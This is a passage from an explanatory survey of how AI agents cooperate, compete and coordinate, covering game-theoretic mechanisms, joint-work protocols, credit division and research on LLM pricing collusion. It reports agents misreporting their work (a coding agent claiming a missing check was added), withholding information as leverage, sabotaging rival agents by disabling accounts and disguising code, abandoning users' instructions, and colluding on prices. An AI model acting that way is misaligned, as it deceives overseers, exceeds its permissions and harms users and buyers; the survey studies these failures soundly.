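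Those boards are hard because the stronger player loses points by helping. If it can finish alone by a shortest route, it ends with 70 points. Giving the weaker player one chip lowers that to 65 but can raise the weaker player's score from 0 to 75. A self-interested agent refuses unless it gets something in return. If the weaker player promises it 20 points on reaching the goal, the scores become 85 and 55, and both are better off. Equal scores of 70 would leave the stronger player no better off than its disagreement point.

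### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents built on the same model might cooperate without any contract, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. Suppose both companies' agents are cleaning, and the furniture maker's agent considers stopping. If it thinks that the sign maker's agent would stop too with probability b, it expects

1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b.

Cleaning brings 2, so it should continue if b is at least one half. Philosophers disagree about this argument. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, not cleaning still brings more, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

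Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

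In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score reflected only random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude still responded to the score even though it was uninformative, while DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they often gave high scores even when their answers rarely matched.

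Kundu and colleagues also let the models play with scores based on real comparisons. Scores from moral and personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain, while scores from a difficult knowledge test recovered almost nothing. Kundu and colleagues rank the better versions just above mediation, but this compares results from the prisoner's dilemma with an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, though with different models. A platform open to strangers should be wary of this mechanism because a forged score could lead an agent to cooperate with a cheat.

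### Mediating the choice of agents

Companies also face a dilemma when they choose which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should mediate this choice too. In one of their examples, two companies each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other does, each company gains by using the cheap model, and the second gains by adding the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, whereas with strong models and no tool, the first would have had 3.91 and the second 4.23.

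If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company is slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss such losses as a possible objection and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off, a requirement their own ban would not meet.

They also apply the idea to existing data on bargaining between 13 language models. If each side picks the model that serves it best, the total payoff is about 0.073. Restricting both sides to certain Gemini models raises that total by 11%. But if the platform also allows one older Gemini model, a new equilibrium appears in which both sides choose it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for companies when both follow the recommendation, raises the total by 30%. The vouchers cost about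 10% of the original total.

The models in the data are old, so the percentages mainly illustrate the method. The older Gemini model example shows why a platform needs good data before it intervenes. A platform that sells models also has a commercial reason to restrict customers to its own, so someone independent should check any claim that a restriction benefits everyone.

### Shared fisheries

Many agents may also share a resource that each can overuse. In Fishbanks, a simulation that John Sterman has run with human teams at MIT for decades, companies decide each round how many boats to send out. More boats bring more profit, but the fish recover slowly. The teams typically destroyed the fish stock within five or six rounds.

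In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by changing what agents tell each other. Under their protocol, an agent shares its decision and how that decision would change in other circumstances, for example that it would keep its fleet small if others did the same. Software combines these signals into shared guidance, such as a sustainable quota, which each agent sees before its next decision. With 12 agents over eight seasons, the fishery still collapsed, but it stayed viable for two seasons longer than when agents exchanged only decisions and reasons.

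*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) reports a better result from a longer run, with six agents over 35 rounds. Under both forms of communication, early overfishing cut the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. Agents that exchanged only decisions and reasons then held back at different times, and the stock stayed at 29. Agents using the new protocol held back together, and the stock recovered to 701. They also caught 30% more fish and earned 74% more profit.

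The improvement came from better timing, since the incentives were the same in both cases. Agents don't have to do what they signal, and Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are not malicious. A company could announce that it will hold back if others do, wait for them to reduce their fleets, and then send out every boat. If the fishery also charged companies for each boat above the quota and shared the money among the rest, companies would have a reason to do what they had announced.

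### Cooperation without formal mechanisms

Where no such charge exists, agents have to persuade each other to hold back and discourage those who don't. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested these skills at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The 25 teams built agents for five kinds of situation, all played out in ordinary language. In one, workers could win higher wages by striking together, but each could earn a day's pay by going to work. In another, two villages had to agree on a common defence against raiders.

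The organisers then placed the agents in new versions of these situations with unfamiliar partners. Some agents formed the majority in a group, which tested whether they would keep cooperating despite a few uncooperative members. Others joined as newcomers and had to recognise the group's conventions.

Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a situation called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

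All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model that sometimes lost track of the task, and several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios. Current models would probably do better. But without a mechanism, stronger models also defected almost every time in Tewolde and colleagues' games. A designer therefore shouldn't expect better language skills alone to make agents cooperate on jobs like cleaning the milling machine.

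## Solving a shared problem together

Agents can get in each other's way even when they share a goal. Suppose the workshop has two of its own agents improve its booking website. One adds a waiting list and the other adds a way to cancel bookings. Neither gains anything if the other fails, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat. But both have to change the same code, and if each ignores what the other is doing, the website may stop working.

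### From splitting to merging

A protocol for joint work needs rules for five steps:

1. Split the problem into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. The waiting list and the cancellations are an awkward split, because a cancelled slot should go to whoever is first on the list.
2. Assign each part to an agent, for example by rotation or through the Contract Net.
3. Share the partial results that others need. The cancellations agent should publish the format of its records early, so that the other agent can write code to read them.
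4. Resolve clashes, for example by giving one agent the final decision on each file.
5. Merge the parts and test them together, because two features that work separately may fail in combination.

A planner can prevent many clashes before the work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method in which each task comes with a list of the code it will touch. Agents that work at the same time get lists that don't overlap, and code that defines a shared format goes in before code that relies on it. The method fails if the lists are wrong or the agents ignore them.

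### Distributed constraint optimisation

Sometimes a problem can't be split into independent parts, and each agent knows only some of the costs. Computer scientists model this as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent sets the values of one or more variables, and each constraint assigns a cost to certain combinations of values. The agents look for the combination with the lowest total cost, without sending everything they know to a central computer.

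Suppose three of the workshop's agents schedule three jobs: painting some panels, collecting them by van and servicing the milling machine. Each job can take place in the morning or the afternoon. The panels need to dry before the van comes, and servicing the machine raises dust that spoils wet paint. The costs in dollars are as follows.

| | Van in morning | Van in afternoon | Service in morning | Service in afternoon |
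|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Painting in morning** | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| **Painting in afternoon** | 40 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

The van agent knows only the first two columns and the service agent only the last two. They can find the best schedule by passing messages along a chain:

1. The van agent works out its best response to each painting time. If painting is in the morning, the van should come in the afternoon, at a cost of 10. If painting is in the afternoon, the van should come in the morning, at a cost of 40. It sends these two costs to the painting agent.
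2. The painting agent adds them to its own costs. If the service is in the morning, the best it can do is to paint in the afternoon, for a total of 0 + 40 = 40. If the service is in the afternoon, it should paint in the morning, for 20 + 10 = 30. It sends these two totals to the service agent.
3. The service agent chooses the afternoon, because 30 is less than 40, and tells the painting agent. The painting agent chooses the morning and tells the van agent, which chooses the afternoon.

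The agents can find the best of the eight possible schedules with four messages. Adrian Petcu and Boi Faltings introduced the general version of this method, called DPOP, in 2005.

In a simpler method, each agent keeps changing its own choice as long as that lowers the total, but the agents can get stuck. If the service and the van are in the morning and painting is in the afternoon, the total is 40. Any single change raises it to at least 50, and the agents can reach 30 only by changing all three choices together.

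DPOP needs few messages, but they can be very large. If an agent's best choice depends on the choices of six others with ten options each, the table it sends has a million entries. Other methods keep the messages small but may need an enormous number of them, so designers of large systems often settle for a good solution instead of the best one.

These methods also rely on honest reports. If an outside company did the painting and disliked mornings, it could overstate the cost of a morning job by $20. The service agent would then choose the morning, and the true total would rise from 30 to 40.

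### Joint commitment

A good schedule doesn't help if an agent silently abandons it. Suppose the painting agent discovers at 9 a.m. that the workshop has run out of paint. It has no reason to keep trying, but if it stops without telling the others, the van will make a wasted trip.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Teamwork* (1991), argued that a joint commitment involves more than several agents having the same goal. Under their definition, an agent may stop pursuing the shared goal only if it comes to believe one of three things:

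- the team has already achieved the goal;
- the team cannot achieve it;
- the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

The agent must then tell every other member of the team, and this duty lasts until they all know. So if the painting agent stops, it has to tell the van and service agents why.

The third condition needs careful wording. Agents that agreed to finish the panels for a particular customer are free to stop if that customer cancels. But an agreement to work together unless something better comes up hardly commits them to anything.

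Agents can waste time by telling each other everything. In Milind Tambe's STEAM system (1997), an agent compares the cost of sending a message with the expected cost of staying silent, which is the cost if the others don't have the information multiplied by the chance that they don't. If a wasted trip costs $40 and there is a 10% chance that the van agent hasn't received the news about the paint, a message is worth sending if it costs less than $4. Messages can also get lost, so the protocol should specify what an agent does by default when no message arrives. For example, the van might leave only if the painting agent has confirmed by noon that the panels are ready.

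### Why two coding agents did worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks much like the work on the booking website. Each agent added one feature to the same program, working in its own copy but free to message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four.

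Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly improve the success rate. One pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit, but never discussed what values their code should use. Early planning seemed to help, as edits clashed in 29.4% of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

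Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the agent's copy of the code, so it had no way to verify the report.

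Cohen and Levesque's rule would not catch this agent, because it believed, or at least reported, that it had achieved the goal. The protocol also has to make promises checkable. *GenCoord* (2026) describes a system in which a proposal becomes a commitment only after software checks that it is compatible with the rest of the plan. The software then checks whether the agents carry it out. *AECP* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming by comparing each agent's code with its recorded commitments.

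Better organisation can remove much of the disadvantage. *Relic* (2026) compared three arrangements on 47 of the same tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using the Relic system 28. Another option is to put one agent in charge of merging, though the team then depends heavily on that agent. CooperBench (2026), which reports later results on the benchmark, found that a lead agent resolved most clashes, but that 87% of the remaining failures involved a broken or incomplete merge.

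### When helping costs nothing

Programming is difficult, so failures there may reflect a lack of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which cooperation should be easy. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each completed task it submits, but all agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

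An agent therefore loses nothing by helping, and its instructions require it to help. Simple software that always requests, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks. To find out why language models completed fewer, Yadav and colleagues ran two further versions. In one, software made all the requests, so the agents only had to send what others asked for and submit their tasks; in the other, software answered all the requests. They also tested two remedies separately. The scores below are percentages of 204 tasks, and the last two columns convert the published improvements to the same scale.

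| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
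| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when software sent the information for them, but badly when they had to send it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld help. The evidence is strongest for o3. It planned to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of its private notes, and described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no such plans.

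The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the normal game it answered 94.6% of requests, and its score fell only when software sent requests to every holder in every round. It may have handled the larger number of messages poorly.

The explicit protocol had three instructions: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit a task as soon as you can. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. Yadav and colleagues present the protocol as the remedy for models that lack competence and the payment for models that withhold information. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this pattern, because it withheld information but gained more from the protocol than from the payment. A designer should probably start with the protocol because it is free.

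The payments are also larger than they look, because a task needs four pieces and the bonuses can total $4,000 on a task worth $10,000. In the experiment, this money came from outside the group. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated well, did slightly worse with payments. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Coordination failure, collusion and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports what happened when the company gave groups of newer Claude models more freedom. In the most successful experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's findings. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation, and roughly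 half its findings were outside the assigned sections. Within those sections, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of computation. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than either alone.

Groups did worse when their members depended on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their changes. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Neither specifies how agents should resolve conflicting changes.

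Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at once. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could process only a limited number of jobs sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

The pricing experiment had the opposite problem: the agents coordinated too well. Three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost each of them 10. Competition should push prices down towards that cost. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so removing the private channel was not enough to protect buyers.

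In the sabotage experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing that their tasks conflicted. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent locked the others out and later reversed this. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to use whichever language won a speed test. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, possibly against those users' wishes. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but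 favour Rust.

The setup made sabotage easy because the agents had wide control over a shared machine and no rule for handling contradictory orders. A protocol could require agents to register their goals before changing anything, and to stop and ask a person when two goals conflict. It could also prevent agents from locking each other out.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team usually uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this by capping the total number of steps. It tested four ways of organising a team on six kinds of task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how the average success rate changed relative to a single agent.

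| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| System administration | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Step-by-step planning | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can examine filings, news and market data at the same time, but the planning task, set in the game Minecraft, does not suit one. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing.

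The best predictor of whether adding agents helped was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made results worse. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation cases on two of the tasks. It calls the threshold a practical rule, which has exceptions. For example, a single agent succeeded on 63% of office tasks, but one team design still did slightly better.

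Theory also gives a reason to expect single agents to do well. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) point out that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly therefore can't do worse than one that sees only messages. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. When all were allowed the same amount of reasoning, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every amount tested except the smallest. The argument is weaker for long or cluttered material, because models use such material imperfectly and a team can filter it.

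*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team of agents had an insignificant advantage of 1.5 percentage points over a single agent with the same budget. When the team received two to three times as much computation, it tied with the single agent.

Teams look better on very hard problems with large compute budgets. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared different ways of organizing 100 agents. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The gains were largest where individual agents rarely succeeded. Using teams raised the score from 19.0 to 54.8 on a task that involved putting a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that tested both.

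The number of agents matters less when the models are strong. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models' rates stayed fairly stable. It makes sense for the workshop to try one agent first. If it usually succeeds, adding more will probably raise the cost without improving the results. Several small teams are worth trying if the single agent usually fails and the work divides cleanly.

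### Speaking order and early agreement

When agents discuss a question, the first answer can influence all the later ones. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested this with one strong and two weaker models, which answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, speaking in a fixed order and then deciding by majority. When the strong and weak models started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. The strong model alone scored 62.3%, so the group did better in either order, though it gave twelve answers per question instead of one.

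Other studies also found that going first can help. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models alone and in pairs. Models did worse in pairs, but recovered much of the loss when the stronger model led before handing over. In the two-sided debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that went first won significantly more than half the time.

The advantage can reverse when agents have different preferences and must compromise. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), groups of three agents planned trips. Speaking order made no significant difference when their preferences matched, but when they conflicted, the group more often accepted proposals from the second and third speakers, who had already heard what the others wanted. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents scheduled meetings, speaking first affected how much private information an agent exposed, but not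 the quality of the schedule.

Early agreement is a problem when important facts are spread across the group. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents in the groups either didn't share their private facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree.

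These findings support a protocol in which every agent writes down its facts and its answer before reading anyone else's. The group then sees all the facts before anyone proposes a decision. If the agents must speak in turn, the workshop can let the strongest agent speak first on questions of fact and rotate the order when the agents' interests differ.

### Fair shares of work and credit

If the agents belong to different companies, the companies also have to divide the work and the proceeds. Giving each the same number of jobs may not be fair. In the painting example, the cheapest schedule puts the service in the afternoon, when protecting the wet panels costs $20. If a separate company handled the service and had to pay the $20 alone, it could reasonably ask the others to contribute, since any other schedule would cost the group at least $10 more.

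Credit is harder to divide, because one agent's visible output often depends on another's help. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the agent that submitted a task got all the revenue, and those that had supplied the information got nothing. Paying programming agents by the number of files they complete would similarly reward them for not helping each other.

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to measure each agent's contribution to a team. If the agents join one at a time, each gets credit for how much it raises the team's value when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

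Suppose A cuts panels, and B and C finish them. A and B together produce $60, as do A and C, and all three produce $90. Any other group produces nothing.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **20** |

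A gets the most because the other agents can't produce anything without it. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of its shares in each.

To calculate the shares exactly, the workshop needs to know what every possible group of agents would produce. There are 7 groups with three agents, 1,023 with ten and more than a billion with 30. Finding a group's value may mean rerunning the whole task with only that group. At $5 a run, exact shares for ten agents would cost about $5,000. The workshop can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join. With 30 agents, 100 orders require at most 3,000 runs, but halving the error takes about four times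 as many orders.

Companies can also manipulate the rule by creating more agents. If A's owner splits its work between two agents that are both essential, their combined share rises from $50 to $65, while B and C drop to $12.50 each. The workshop should therefore calculate shares for companies rather than individual agents.

Equal division would give each company $30. It wouldn't break up the team, since A and B would get $60 between them, exactly what they could produce without C. But A could fairly object that its work is worth more than B's or C's. Equal division is the better rule when the sum is too small to justify measuring contributions, or when nobody can measure them reliably. When every agent is essential or all are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives equal shares anyway, so there is no need to calculate it.

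Equal division also gives every agent a reason to help the others. If the ten agents in the information-sharing experiment had split their revenue equally, each would have earned $1,000 whenever any of them completed a task, with no outside money needed. But each would also have kept only a tenth of what its own extra effort produced. Equal division therefore works best in small teams, or where agents can see when another stops contributing.

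## Where agents should compete and where they should cooperate

The furniture maker and the sign maker are both better off when they both clean the milling machine, and this harms nobody else. Two sellers who agree to hold back their output also benefit, but their customers pay more. Economists call such an agreement collusion, meaning cooperation that benefits the agents at the expense of people outside it. Whether agents should compete or cooperate therefore depends largely on whom their cooperation would harm, and a designer can't tell that from the agents' payoffs alone.

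### Two sellers and their neighbours

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price depends on how much they sell between them:

price = 12 − total output.

If one seller offers 4 units, the other earns q × (8 − q) by offering q units, which is largest when q is also 4. In equilibrium they therefore sell 8 units between them at a price of 4 and earn 16 each. The first unit is worth nearly 12 to its buyer and the eighth about 4, so buyers gain 4 per unit on average, or 32 in all. Total welfare, which here means the sellers' profits plus the buyers' gain, is 64.

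If the sellers collude, they do best by selling 6 units at a price of 6. They gain 4 and the buyers lose 14, so total welfare falls to 54.

Now suppose that making each unit also causes 6 worth of pollution for people who live nearby.

| | Competing (8 units) | Colluding (6 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profits | 32 | 36 |
| Buyers' gain | 32 | 18 |
| **Total for sellers and buyers** | **64** | **54** |
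| Harm to neighbours | −48 | −36 |
| **Total including neighbours** | **16** | **18** |

The same restraint is now the better outcome. With these numbers, it is better whenever the harm is more than 5 per unit.

To the sellers, both versions look like the cleaning game. Each seller earns 16 if both compete and 18 if both hold back, but one that breaks the agreement can offer 4.5 units and earn 20.25. Repetition, contracts and mediators can prevent this, and they work equally well whether the agreement protects the neighbours or exploits the buyers. Tewolde and colleagues, who tested these mechanisms, warn that the resulting cooperation can be collusion.

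Even when restraint is right, the sellers are the wrong ones to decide how much, because they would choose to produce 6 units whatever the harm. That happens to be the best output when the harm is 6 per unit. If the harm were 2 per unit, the best output would be 10, more than even competing sellers would offer. If it were 9, the best output would be 3.

A charge of 3 per unit would also bring competing sellers down to 6 units. They would keep 18 in profit instead of 36, and the 18 raised by the charge could go to the neighbours. The charge only has this effect if the sellers still compete, since colluding sellers would cut output further, to 4.5 units.

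### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much is lost when everyone chooses independently. It divides total welfare in the worst equilibrium by the highest total that anyone could have arranged, so 100% means that nothing is lost. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down, as *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) does, and then a higher number means a bigger loss.)

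Whether agents should produce more or less depends on whose welfare the designer counts. For sellers and buyers together, the best total is 72, reached when the sellers give away 12 units, and competition achieves 64. For the sellers alone, competition achieves 32 out of 36, and for sellers, buyers and neighbours together, it achieves 16 out of 18. Competition achieves 89% of the best total in all three cases, but reaching that total requires more output in the first case and less in the other two. The price of anarchy therefore shows how much better a coordinated outcome could be, but not what the agents should do differently.

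Letting agents choose independently often reduces total welfare by less than the worst case suggests. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) studied markets where AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. These auctions don't reward honest bids, so a job can go to the wrong agent. In the worst case, the auction achieves only 63% of the best possible welfare.

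Close rivals raise that guarantee. If a second agent always values the job at half the expected top value or more, the auction achieves at least 82%. Rivals that are usually but not always close also help if there are enough of them. If each comes within 10% of the expected top value on only 90% of jobs, the guarantee stays at about 63% with two such agents, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. In simulations based on data about real models, the losses were often much smaller than these limits allow. The calculations leave out effects on outsiders, so they don't cover cases like the polluting sellers.

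### Agents that cooperate at other people's expense

Language-model agents can learn to hold back in this way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro play two games, one about sharing a network and one about choosing quantities.

In the network game, agents bid for a fixed capacity, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, get half the capacity and gain 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they still get half each but gain 0.9.

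Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled at the equilibrium. In another version, agents were told to seek the highest total over ten rounds, with the explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone. These agents cut their bids and ended up close to the best joint result. One of them bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2, and kept its bid there, reasoning that the opponent would lower its bid to match and their profits would become equal.

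Yao and colleagues call the result socially optimal, but they count only the agents' payoffs. In the example, cooperation lowers the network operator's income from 1 to 0.2 and gives neither agent more capacity, so it only transfers 0.8 from the operator to the agents.

The quantity game is a Cournot market, the standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Its payoffs are the same as in the two-seller example, with 15 in place of 12. Both agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, the quantity a cartel would choose. With two sellers, that would raise the price from 5 to 7.5.

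The researchers then made one agent's opponent overproduce. The agent retaliated by raising its own quantity back to 5, and returned to 3.75 once the opponent cut back. The agents stopped cooperating in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

Fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning. Yao and colleagues described the agents' choices with a formula that gives some weight to the other agent's payoff and penalizes choosing very different quantities. The formula accounts for fairness between the agents but not toward the people on the other side of the market. Instructing agents to be fair could therefore make collusion worse.

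The experiment shows more about what agents can do when encouraged to cooperate than about what they do unprompted. The prompt for the network game told them to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish exploitation. Agents asked to maximise long-run gains without this advice changed their choices slowly and cautiously. Cooperation also broke down when agents could see only the total, not each other's choices, although the total was enough to work out their payoffs. A designer who wants agents to compete could therefore publish totals and keep individual choices private.

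### Pricing software

Economists worried about software collusion before language models could set prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price. Sara Fish and colleagues later put GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Their prices also rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose. The agents' plans often expressed concern about price wars.

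*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended this work to markets with four sellers. It used four models, each the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning kept to a minimum. Sellers set prices for 200 rounds and could not communicate. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a cartel would have charged 2.05. The last column below shows what share of a perfect cartel's extra profit the sellers captured when all four used the same model.

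| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Share of cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because of competition. Those who still bought paid more than a cartel would have charged.

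Mixing models made little difference on average, but results varied with the combination. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the cartel's extra profit, while a market with one seller of each model captured 2%. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold the price up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. An authority looking for whoever raised the price would therefore have found one of the sellers that gained least.

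How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally drives prices close to cost. Agents that saw a full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that authorities can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone.

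*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to expect less collusion in practice. It finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more to gain by undercutting now. But Lee cites field research on German petrol stations that found evidence of harm. Margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

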